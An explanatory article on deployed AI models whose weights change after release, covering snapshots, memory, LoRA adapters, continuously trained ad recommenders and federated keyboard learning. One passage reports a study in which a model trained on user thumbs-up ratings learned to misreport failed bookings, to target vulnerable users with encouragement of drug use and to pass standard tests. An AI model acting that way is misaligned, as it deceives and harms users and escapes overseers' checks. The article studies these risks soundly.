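# Weight updates after release in deployed AI systems

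## What it means for a model's weights to change after release

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of computer code and a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model writes in reply to a given text. Usually a company finishes training a model, tests it and releases it, and the weights then stay the same until a new version is ready. But advertising models, phone keyboards and some coding assistants continue to train on what their users do, at intervals ranging from minutes to months.

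### How training sets the weights

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns the tokens into lists of numbers, and multiplies those lists by a series of weight tables. It then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next a little more probable.

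Pretraining repeats this process over billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text the way people tend to write but not yet very useful as an assistant.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Part of it is more imitation, this time of good answers that the developer has chosen. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answer instead of copying a correct one, and a person, another model or an automatic check (such as software tests) gives it a score, called the reward signal. An algorithm, often a policy gradient method, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Unlike pretraining, which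 moves the weights towards reproducing what people have written, reinforcement learning can favour answers that no person would have written, as long as they score well.

During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and eventually picks one to release. Servers load that checkpoint and use it to answer every user. They read the weights again for each new token but never modify them. The same question can still get different answers because the software picks each token partly at random, so a different answer is weak evidence that the model has changed.

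A snapshot is a checkpoint released under a name that will always refer to the same weights. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and that any new version ships under a new ID. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved the alias "chat-latest" to a new snapshot on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A developer who used that alias in an app in the summer had different weights by the winter without changing any code.

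### Two ways to remember a name

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that her name is Ines. On Thursday she opens a new conversation, and it greets her by name. Has the model learned something?

If a chatbot greets Ines by name on Thursday because she introduced herself on Monday, its weights probably haven't changed. More likely, the software around the model saved a note on Monday and inserted it before her message on Thursday, without showing it to her. Other users are served by the same weights, and given the same note, the model would have greeted any of them as Ines. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* confirms that ChatGPT can remember a name a user provides. With chat history turned on, it may also use the name on the account, so Ines might be greeted by name without ever having introduced herself.

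This kind of memory can look a lot like learning. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that goes through past chats and rewrites what the system has stored. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went. The product feeds these notes to the model as text, and the model's weights don't change. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a guide for software developers, suggests that the right question about any reported learning gain is "what state was allowed to change?"

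The other explanation is that the name has gone into the weights. For a single user the cheapest way to do this is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The standard method comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take one of the model's tables of weights, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here A has k columns but only r rows, and B has d rows but only r columns, where r (the rank) is a small number. When a list of k numbers x arrives from the previous layer, the model computes Wx as before. Alongside, A boils x down to r numbers, each a measure of how strongly the input matches some pattern that training has picked out. B turns those r numbers into a correction of full length, and the model adds it to Wx. In Ines's case, very roughly, A would register that the conversation has reached a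 point where a name belongs, and B would tilt the output towards "Ines". (Really the effect would spread over many tables, and nobody could put a finger on the entry that holds the name.)

Because B and A are thin, they hold far fewer numbers than W. In GPT-3, a 2020 model, d and k can both be 12,288, so W holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 2, B and A together hold 49,152. Hu and colleagues found a rank of one or two sufficient in their experiments. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the released one. The operator can keep B and A in a separate file or add BA into W, in which case the model runs at its ordinary speed. Subtracting BA restores the original weights.

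Researchers have built systems that remember a user through weight changes, as in the weight version of Ines's greeting. *DPPM* (2026) describes a system that divides a user's history into chronological segments and compresses each one. A second network then generates the matrices A and B directly from the compressed segments, and the model answers later questions without the history in its prompt. *User as Engram* (2026) instead stores facts about each user as local edits to the model's parameters, and particular sequences of words trigger those edits.

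Ines can't tell from a greeting whether the model is using a saved note or changed weights, but the difference matters if she wants to be forgotten. She can find and delete a saved note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* compares removing a pattern from weights to brain surgery and says that no one knows how to do it reliably. That claim is too strong for a personal adapter, which the company can delete, but about right for weights that all users share. Once training has mixed Ines's chats with everyone else's, there is no separate adapter update BA to subtract, and going back to an older checkpoint would also discard everything else the model had learned since.

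### What else can change a product's behaviour

Memory and adapters are two of several ways a deployed system can change after release. The table groups all of these ways by whether they change the weights, and shows how Ines's name could enter the system through each.

| What changes | Do the weights change? | How the name could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory and retrieval | No | The software puts a saved note or an old chat into the prompt |
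| System prompt (hidden instructions ahead of the user's text) | No | The company includes the account name |
| Serving software | No | No route of its own |
| Quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits) | Yes, by rounding; the model learns nothing | None |
| New snapshot behind an alias | Yes, all at once | Only if her chats were among the training data |
| Online training | Yes, for all users, again and again | Through training on her chats; it might then surface for strangers |
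| Per-user adapter | Only the small added set | Through B and A made from her history |
| Test-time training | Some of them, usually only for the input at hand | From the current conversation, and usually gone afterwards |

Changes to serving software leave a model's weights alone but can be mistaken for weight updates. Anthropic warns that request routers, safety classifiers and token-sampling logic can all change while the weights stay fixed, and says such a change is the most likely cause when a model with a stable ID starts behaving differently. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. It did not say whether the fix changed any weights.

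Quantization is hard to classify because it changes the stored weights without adding any information about users. To save memory, an operator may store each weight as a small whole number, with a scale factor shared by a group of weights. With four bits per weight, each whole number can take only sixteen values. The weights on the server therefore differ from those produced by training, and a test of one version is not, strictly speaking, a test of the other.

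A model with fixed weights can still improve with use. *Dejavu* (2025), a robotics paper, keeps the robot's network frozen and lets it consult a growing bank of recorded attempts. The success rate rose as the bank grew. The paper gives reproducibility as one reason for the design, since a model that keeps updating is "a moving target". Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a 2026 industry newsletter, expects the wider market to adopt memory and revised instructions first and routine weight updates later, because weight updates need good answers on privacy, data poisoning and rollback.

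### Why testers want the weights to hold still

A safety test before release covers only the weights that the testers ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the normal sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A testing body receives a model, tries to get dangerous help from it and writes a report. The report is useful to the public because the company then releases the same model. If training continues after release, users interact with later versions of the model that the testers never examined.

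The essay's example is a coding assistant that refuses to write attack software. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. An update that rewards the model for satisfying users will teach it to give way a little sooner. After thousands of such exchanges, the report on its refusals is out of date, even though there was no attack. This is a thought experiment, and the essay includes no measurements.

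*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) simulates repeated weight updates based on user feedback. Other language models played the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and rated its responses thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version and trained it again. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, and encouraging drug use in users who wanted to hear that. When only 2 percent of the users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration.

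The researchers wrote the vulnerable users to be gullible, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic, so the experiment cannot show how often a live product would fail this way. It does show that the mechanism doesn't require a malicious user. It also shows that repeating the old tests after each update may not be enough, since the model could well pass them.

A model's ordinary decency comes largely from text that people wrote and from post-training that the developer could supervise, but rewards collected during use may encourage different behaviour. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes deployment as another phase of post-training, with a new objective (do well at the assigned job) and data that nobody selected for good conduct. It compares this to the way people paid by the billable hour can become less honest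 about their time. How far the model drifts depends on whether anything limits the updates. Developers can penalise distance from the starting weights or regularly mix in some of the original safety training, though both slow learning.

Safety training is not stored separately from the rest of what a model learns, so later weight updates can alter it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI) describes two ways a safe model could drift. Malicious users may feed it poisoned data, or new learning may accidentally overwrite its safety training. The general problem of new learning overwriting old, known as catastrophic forgetting, is also the paper's explanation for why today's language models are mostly static.

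*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) disputes that keeping a system fixed is safer. It argues that the world keeps changing, so a fixed system either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This seems plainly correct for an advertising model that meets new advertisements every hour. It is less persuasive for a chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon, because last year's right answer is still right. Even a good update produces weights that earlier tests and reviews did not cover. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released checkpoint accumulates (benchmark results, adversarial testing, integration tests, perhaps an outside sign-off) and points out that all of it refers to one specific set of weights.

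Even with fixed weights, a chatbot with months of notes about Ines differs somewhat from the one testers evaluated with an empty memory. The LessWrong essay predicts that such accumulated state will make testing harder even when it is all text, though people can still read the text.

### Four things to ask of any update

An update's consequences for users and testers depend on which weights the company changes, whose data it trains them on, how often it changes them, and who outside the company can see the update.

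If an update changes only one user's adapter, a mistake affects only that user and can be fixed by deleting a small file, whereas a mistake in the shared weights affects everyone at once. The source of the training data determines who can influence the model, whether paid raters, all users or a vocal few, and whose private details might appear in someone else's answer. The frequency of updates limits how much checking can be done between versions. A two-week review can keep up with quarterly releases but not hourly ones.

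How much users can see of these changes varies most of all. Anyone who downloads an open model can compare the weights of two versions number by number. A business that pays for a pinned snapshot relies on the provider's promise not to change it. Someone using a chat app mostly has to rely on the product name and whatever the company chooses to announce. OpenAI, for example, updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 and kept the name. The Oxford essay starts from the premise that deployed chatbots are frozen, but it acknowledges that there is little transparency about how frequently companies update them.

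## Advertising and recommendation systems that train continuously

Advertising companies trained live models on their users' behaviour years before ChatGPT existed. When someone searches Google for "buy flowers", an auction decides which ads appear, in what order and at what price. The auction uses the advertisers' bids and a model's estimate of how likely the person is to click on each ad. Whether the person then clicks shows how good the estimate was.

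### One click, one update

McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe the system Google used for search ads. Its model was a logistic regression, which has a single layer where a language model has many. Each time the system considers an ad, it draws up a list of features x, such as the words in the query, the text of the ad and the country. In the simplest case a feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model adds up the weights w of the features that are present and converts the sum into a probability:

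p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x))

The page then shows the ad. A click gives the label y = 1, and no click gives y = 0. Training adjusts each weight by

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η(p − y)xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A feature that was absent has x = 0, so its weight stays where it was.

Here is one update for a florist's ad, with invented weights and a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Before | After a click | After no click |
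|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, present for every ad | −3.000 | −2.912 | −3.012 |
| Query contains "flowers" | 0.600 | 0.688 | 0.588 |
| Ad is from this florist | 0.400 | 0.488 | 0.388 |
| Sum | −2.000 | −1.736 | −2.036 |
| Predicted chance of a click | 11.9% | 15.0% | 11.5% |

When the model predicts an 11.9 percent chance of a click, a click moves the weights about seven times as far as a non-click does. If people do click 11.9 percent of the time, non-clicks are about seven times as common as clicks, so the two kinds of update cancel out on average and the predictions settle near the true rate.

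The model uses the new weights for the next person who searches for flowers, even when the ad is from a different florist. If that florist's own weight is also 0.4, the predicted click rate for its ad rises from 11.9 to 13.9 percent because an earlier user clicked on the first florist's ad.

A single learning rate is crude, since the word "flowers" turns up constantly and a new florist hardly ever. Google gave each weight its own rate, which shrank as examples of that feature accumulated. This cut the model's ranking error by 11.2 percent, in a system where McMahan and colleagues considered 1 percent a large improvement. (Ranking error here is 1 − AUC, and AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.)

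The engineers also used the same stream of clicks to test the model. The model makes each prediction before the user responds, so they could record the prediction, compare it with what the user did, and only then train on the example. They broke the results down by country and query topic, because results can improve on average while getting worse for some of these groups.

### Late clicks and broken machines

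Ignoring an ad produces no event to record, so a system that learns from non-clicks has to choose how long to wait for a click before counting its absence. Too short a wait mislabels late clicks as non-clicks, while too long a wait means the model trains on outdated data. Choosing a waiting time is harder for purchases, because a buyer may take days to decide.

Google's click model got its data from a service based on Photon, which Ananthanarayanan, Basker and colleagues describe in *Photon* (2013). A web server logs each search with an identifier. Another server, possibly on another continent, logs the click with the same identifier, and Photon matches the two records, on average in under ten seconds. When the click's record arrives first, Photon puts it aside and tries again later.

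Google also bills advertisers from these matched records, so counting a click twice overcharges an advertiser and missing one loses Google money. To avoid both errors, at least two data centres process every click independently and check a shared register of clicks already matched. The service continues if one centre fails. The register covers only a fixed number of days, and Photon discards any click that arrives later because it can no longer check whether the click is a duplicate.

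*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system keeps the features of recent requests in memory and moves older ones to disk, so it can still match a purchase to a request made days earlier. But it saves a full backup of its training weights only once a day, so a machine that fails can lose a day's learning.

ByteDance accepts this because, by the paper's estimate, each failure affects few users. With 1,000 machines storing the weights and a 0.01 percent chance that each will fail on a given day, one machine fails about every ten days. If the service has 15 million daily users spread evenly across the machines, each failure loses one day's feedback from 15,000 of them. The engineers had expected to need more frequent backups, but found that the previous day's model worked "embarrassingly well".

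### How fresh the weights need to be

Most of Monolith's weights are in embedding tables, which hold a separate row of numbers for each user, video or other item. The rest are dense weights, the weights of the shared layers that every prediction passes through. Online training changes both, but Monolith sends them to the live service on different schedules. About every minute, it sends the embedding rows that have changed since the last transfer. It sends the dense weights once a day, when traffic is lowest.

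Users therefore get predictions from this minute's rows combined with last night's layers. That combination may never have existed on the training machines, in which case no checkpoint saved there would match the model serving users. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss of quality from the mismatch.

To measure the effect of update frequency, the researchers simulated online training on a week of public advertising data from Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days, then updated it at regular intervals through the last two. With no updates, the AUC was about 79.4 percent. Updating every five hours raised it to 79.66, every hour to 79.78 and every half hour to 79.80. The paper concludes that the interval should be as short as possible, but hourly updates achieved nearly all the gain in this test, which did not include one-minute intervals.

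In ByteDance's live test on one advertising model in production, online training beat batch training by 14 to 18 percent in AUC on each of seven days. The paper doesn't say how old the batch-trained model was, and a very old one would make the gain from online training look larger.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that fresher data improved predictions, but much less than good features or the right type of model did. Facebook's model combined logistic regression with decision trees, which sort examples by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the combination beat either method alone by over 3 percent.

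These findings are compatible. In the Criteo simulation, half-hourly updates reduced the ranking error by about 1.8 percent, which would have counted as a large improvement at Google even though the figure looks small. Models also go out of date faster on some services than on others. *Streaming logging pipeline of home timeline prediction system*, from Twitter (now X), argued that even a model a couple of days old can be irrelevant, because trends and events on the site change quickly.

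### Recommenders built like language models

Since 2025 some of these systems have become internally similar to chatbots. Older recommenders score a list of candidates, whereas generative recommenders generate the identifier of the item they suggest one token at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence. The first token selects a broad region of the catalogue, and later tokens narrow the choice.

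The Chinese video app company Kuaishou has published the most about training such models on live data. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes models with up to 2.6 billion weights and a training pipeline that processes about 18 billion examples a day. After pretraining, post-training runs on the live stream of viewing data. This stage drops the half of viewing sessions with the shortest playing time and trains the model to imitate the rest. For 1 percent of the users in that data, the model also generates 512 suggestions per user, and a second model scores them for reinforcement learning.

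As reinforcement learning lowered the probability of poor suggestions, it also caused the model to generate far more identifiers that matched no video. Kuaishou's engineers could spot this fault easily because a computer can check any identifier against the catalogue. They added a reward for valid identifiers.

Kuaishou's advertising model, GR4AD, has 0.16 billion weights and serves more than 400 million users. According to *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026), imitation and reinforcement learning run together on the live data stream rather than in separate stages, and the training system pushes new weights to the servers in real time. A related Kuaishou model for live-stream ads trains continually on user behaviour but, according to *TAGR* (2026), applies its reward-driven updates only intermittently, to keep its preferences stable.

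Changing the weights of a busy service takes some care. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RecoGEM*, describe how Kuaishou does it. The server loads the new weights alongside the old ones and briefly holds back new requests while those in progress finish. Then it switches over, so no request ever runs on a mixture of versions. At its busiest the cluster made 107 of these changes a minute. (Each is one update on one server process, so there were fewer distinct versions than that.)

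*Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, that receives new weights every 10 minutes. The system first spends 15 minutes gathering listening events into sessions. Half of all events reach an updated model within 45 minutes, and 99 percent within an hour. Some parts of the system stay fixed, including the component that assigns each track its identifier.

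*Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) describes ByteDance's advertising model for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. The model trains on streaming data, and its index of ads refreshes every few minutes or more often.

All these companies report business gains. GR4AD raised advertising revenue by up to 4.2 percent over the system it replaced, and Sona increased active users on smart speakers by 4.53 percent. But both figures come from comparing a complete new design with an old one, so neither measures the value of continuous training alone.

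The tests also differ from the safety tests that precede a chatbot's release. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes how Kuaishou tests each proposed change on a random 5 percent of traffic for seven days. If the trial models keep learning during that week, as the production system does, their weights change, so the company is approving a training recipe rather than a fixed set of weights. An outside examiner who wanted to approve every set of Sona's weights would have to review 144 sets a day. Outsiders know about these update schedules largely from the companies' own papers.

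*WeightRec* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental alternative to ordinary incremental training. A language model inspects a recommender and writes each weight change as a short program that specifies which weights to alter and how, so the updates would leave a readable record. After three rounds of updates, the method outperformed incremental training by an average of 25 percent on a standard ranking measure. The experiments used stored datasets, not a live service.

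### When a model chooses its own training data

An advertising model's predictions help determine which ads people see, and the model learns mainly about those ads. Suppose two florists bid the same amount, and people would click on the first one's ad 5 percent of the time and the second's 3 percent. The first ad's early viewers all happen to ignore it, so its predicted click rate drops to 2 percent. The second florist then wins every auction, and the first ad's estimate never recovers because nobody sees the ad again.

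Checking predictions against clicks won't reveal this feedback loop, because the system can only check its predictions about the second florist, and those are accurate. The remedy is to show some ads for which the model has little data, at the risk of wasting the space. McMahan and colleagues devised an uncertainty score that takes little computation and can help decide when to take that risk. They also acknowledged that the feedback loop prevented them from giving theoretical guarantees for their method of correcting biased predictions without strong extra assumptions.

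Kuaishou's experiments give a rough idea of how much revenue an advertising system loses by learning only from past choices. When GR4AD trained only on logged behaviour, it raised revenue by 2.80 percent over the old system. Xue and colleagues then added reinforcement learning on a wider set of candidates, some chosen at random, with a reward model estimating what each would earn, and the gain rose to 3.86 percent. Learning beyond past choices doesn't account for all of the increase, because the new training also aimed more directly at revenue. With two standard reinforcement learning methods in place of Kuaishou's own, the improvement was only about 0.4 points.

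The best objection to this remedy is that the reward model learned from ads the platform had already shown, so its predictions about other ads may have the same blind spots. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version of OneRec that relies more on real behaviour. It bases rewards on how long people play a video, compared with other videos of similar length in their history. This avoids reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in an artificial scorer. But a video that nobody has been shown has no playing time, so this method has the original problem too.

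There is also evidence that a feedback loop need not entrench the advertisers who are already ahead. After GR4AD replaced the old system, ad delivery for small and medium-sized advertisers rose by 17.5 percent. Xue and colleagues credit a faster index and identifiers based on an ad's content, which let the model apply what it has learned about similar ads to a new one. This seems a good way to keep small advertisers from falling behind. A seven-day trial is too short, however, to show whether recommendations gradually change what people like.

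### Why a language model can't simply copy this

Recommenders can update every minute partly because each update is small. A single example in Google's click model involved a few hundred features out of billions. Liu and colleagues give the example of 100,000 rows changing in a minute, each with 1,024 four-byte numbers, which comes to about 400 megabytes in a model of several terabytes. In a language model most of the weights are dense, so training on one conversation changes weights that the model uses in every other conversation.

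Generative recommenders have already lost some of this advantage. At Kuaishou, weight updates reached 346 gigabytes per server in the busiest hour of the day. The company can handle this volume because its models are small; GR4AD is about a thousandth the size of GPT-3. Updating a large language model this way would take far more resources.

Reliable labels are also harder to get for a chatbot than for a recommender. A click arrives within seconds and is the outcome the recommender was trained to predict. A chatbot's user may not know whether an answer about a drug dose or a tax rule is correct, and a thumbs-up mostly records that the answer pleased them. A recommender's mistakes are also limited by its catalogue, because it can suggest a bad video only if somebody has already uploaded it.

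Language models may have less need for such frequent updates. Liu and colleagues justify minute-by-minute updates by contrasting people's interests, which can shift from one minute to the next, with language, which they say barely changes over centuries. This contrast is overstated for chatbots, which also have to keep up with news and new software, but they can look those up without changing their weights. The closest equivalent to an advertising click is probably a programmer's decision to accept or reject a coding assistant's suggestion, which takes seconds.

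## Phone keyboards that learn from typing on the device

A phone keyboard's training data doesn't need manual labeling. The keyboard suggests a next word, and the word the user types is the correct answer. But this data consists of private messages, and sometimes passwords. In 2016 Google researchers proposed leaving the text on the phones and training the model there, an approach they called federated learning. Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, was one of the first products to use it.

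### Federated averaging, step by step

The basic method, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It works in rounds:

1. The server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current weights.
2. Each phone trains those weights on its own stored text, usually for several steps.
3. Each phone returns its new weights and keeps the text.
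4. The server averages the returned weights, counting phones with more text more heavily, and begins the next round from the result.

The averaging formula is

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where wₖ is the set of weights from phone k, nₖ is the number of training examples on that phone, and n is the total for all phones in the round. Here is one round for a single weight that starts at 0.50, with invented numbers.

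| Phone | Sentences | Weight after local training | Share of the data | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.24 |
| B | 100 | 0.30 | 10% | 0.03 |
| C | 500 | 0.54 | 50% | 0.27 |
| New shared weight | 1,000 | | | 0.54 |

A plain average would give 0.48, lowering the weight instead of raising it, because phone B's 100 sentences would count as much as phone C's 500. In the next round every phone starts from 0.54, including B, even though training on its own text had lowered the weight.

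Averaging two neural networks does not always produce a working one. In one experiment, two networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. Their average performed badly when they started from different random weights, but better than either network when they started from the same weights. The server therefore begins every round by sending the same weights to each participating phone. Training for several steps on each phone also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters because phones upload slowly.

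### Gboard's first federated models

In *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) trained a next-word model for American English this way. The model had 1.4 million weights and a 10,000-word vocabulary, and phones downloaded it as a 1.4-megabyte file. Each round used updates from 100 to 500 phones. Over 3,000 rounds, which took four or five days, the model trained on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones.

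The team tested the federated network on live users against Gboard's existing model, which predicted words from counts of word sequences, and against an identical network trained on a server with text snippets that users had agreed to share. The top suggestion matched the user's next word 5.24 percent of the time with the existing model, 5.76 percent with the server-trained network and 5.82 percent with the federated one. Click rates for the two networks were practically equal. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a neural network, and federated training gave the same benefit without collecting users' text.

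*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system behind such models, which by then served about 10 million active devices a day across several applications. A phone took part in training only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Because 6 to 10 percent of phones dropped out of a typical round, the server selected 130 percent of the number it needed. Android also checked that each phone and app were genuine, which made it harder to feed the model poisoned data. That check can't stop someone from steering the model by typing on many real phones, and the paper leaves this problem open.

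Gboard is an example of periodic retraining. Google completed the whole training run, compared the finished model with the old one in an A/B test, and only then released it. Users never saw predictions from weights still in training, although a round took two or three minutes, which seems close to the pace of ByteDance's recommender. Each release gives testers a fixed set of weights to examine.

### What an update gives away

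A model update can reveal what a user typed even if the text itself never leaves the phone. The 2016 federated learning paper warned that, in a simple word-counting model, the non-zero parts of an update show exactly which words the user entered. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered typed words with high accuracy, along with much of their order. Adding noise on the phone didn't prevent this.

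One defence is secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the sum of the phones' updates without access to any individual update. Each phone hides its update with a secret mask, and the phones later reveal just enough for the server to remove the masks from the total. The finished model might still have memorised something that one person typed, and preventing that requires differential privacy.

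Differential privacy guarantees that training is about equally likely to produce any given model with or without one person's data. Epsilon (ε) measures the strength of this guarantee. One person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report how Google applied differential privacy to more than twenty keyboard models. Each phone scales down any update larger than a fixed limit, which restricts how much one person can change the weights. The server then adds random noise with a standard deviation seven times that limit. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of phones, so it has less effect when more phones take part in a round. In trials, 6,500 phones with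 this much noise gave about the same accuracy as 500 phones with one-thirteenth as much noise. Timers also kept a phone from taking part again for two to six days.

These models had 2.4 to 6.4 million weights and trained for 430 to 3,600 rounds, on populations that Google estimated at 0.8 to 16.6 million devices. In live A/B tests, the German next-word model was 12.5 percent more accurate than the word-count model it replaced. The American English model was about 0.1 percent more accurate than the neural network it replaced, which had no privacy guarantee, but users picked its suggestions 0.3 to 0.4 percent less often. Other models, which rank candidate words as someone types, raised typing speed by 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

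The privacy guarantee thus had little effect on quality, but it was not very strong. For the ranking models, epsilon ranged from 5.1 to 9.6. An epsilon of 9 allows one user's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 8,100, although this is a worst-case limit and the real leakage may be far smaller. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation, which slowed training noticeably. For the others, users had to trust Google not to examine individual updates on its server.

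### Synthetic text and sealed servers

Google has since looked for ways to make more use of text that no user typed. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had large language models rewrite public web text as phone conversations and invent new ones. Gboard's small models pretrain on this text before they train on users' typing. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) report that next-word accuracy after such pretraining was 22.8 percent higher than after pretraining on ordinary web text. The difference was slight once both versions had trained on users' typing. Synthetic text has made training faster, but the small models still need to train on what real users type. By July 2025, every Gboard production language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee.

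Users' typing plays a much smaller part in Gboard's proofreading feature, which runs on Gemini Nano, a language model small enough for a phone, with a LoRA adapter for correcting errors. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) created about 1.2 million pairs of faulty and correct sentences for the adapter. A large model generated the grammar mistakes, and rules added typing slips. Two small networks, each with about 8 million weights, then scored the correct sentences. One was trained only on public text, and the other was trained further on users' phones. Sentences to which the second network assigned a relatively high probability counted for more, since they probably resembled real phone messages. With the new data, key measures in live tests improved by 2.5 to 7.2 percent. All users get the same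 adapter, whereas some companies build per-user adapters for large models.

Google no longer requires that typing stay on the phone when it trains its small models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their training text and upload it. Only a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server whose memory the operator can't read, can decrypt the text. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process it. The phones no longer do any training, though Google still calls this federated learning.

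The reasons were partly practical. Under the old system, training a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round took 38 days and used data from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Because the data is already on the server, the training program can also space out each phone's contributions evenly, which reduces the noise needed for the same privacy.

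Google tested an English model from the new system with 3.5 million devices in each test group. Typing speed stayed about the same, while the privacy budget (the total leakage the guarantee permits) was a third of the previous model's. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million weights, far fewer than Gemini Nano has. Users must now trust the sealed hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation of this hardware has known security limitations.

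### What Apple has published

Apple has published less about training its keyboard's weights than about gathering statistics from the keyboard. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (2017) describes a way to learn what people type, using data from hundreds of millions of users. Its *Differential Privacy Overview* lists word suggestions (QuickType) and emoji suggestions among the uses. Unlike Gboard's system, Apple's method adds noise to the data before it leaves the phone.

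For example, suppose Apple wants to estimate how many phones have encountered a certain new word. Each phone sends the true answer half the time and otherwise sends yes or no at random. If 30 percent of phones send yes, random answers account for 25 percentage points. The other 5 come from the half that sent the true answer, so about 10 percent of all phones have encountered the word. A phone that has encountered the word is three times as likely to send yes as one that hasn't, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1. Apple can discover a popular word this way without training any weights on the phones.

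For speech recognition, Apple has used a method that falls between collecting statistics and training a model. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how each device builds its own language model from data stored there. Apple tunes only a few settings that control how the model is built, trying different values on many devices and comparing the accuracy they report. The same system can also train neural networks. Google's Daly and colleagues briefly credit it with training models used by QuickType, but they work for a competitor, and Apple's paper is mainly about tuning.

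Apple's clearest published example of weight training involves the model that chooses which app should handle a Siri request. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) first simulated federated training with an epsilon of 2. The model reached 85.2 percent accuracy with 10,000 devices per round and 83 percent with 1,000, compared with 85.6 percent for conventional training. Apple sends the updated shared model to all users.

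Apple says it does not train the larger models behind Apple Intelligence, its suite of generative features, on users' private data or interactions. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how users' emails can still influence training indirectly. Apple generates synthetic emails and sends numerical summaries of them to phones whose owners have opted in. Each phone compares these summaries with a few recent real emails and reports, with noise added, which synthetic email is closest. Apple can then use the most frequently selected synthetic emails to produce training data. The contents of the real emails never leave the phone.

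### Shared models and personal ones

Federated averaging produces one model for everybody, although each phone briefly holds its own version during a round. Google promised in its original announcement, quoted in Big Medium's *Federated Learning*, that this improved local version "can also be used immediately". The production system that Bonawitz and colleagues described two years later did not use the local version for suggestions. In an experiment reported in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) trained the shared network further on individual phones and found that a significant fraction of users benefited. Part of the experiment's purpose was to identify users for whom the personal version was worse.

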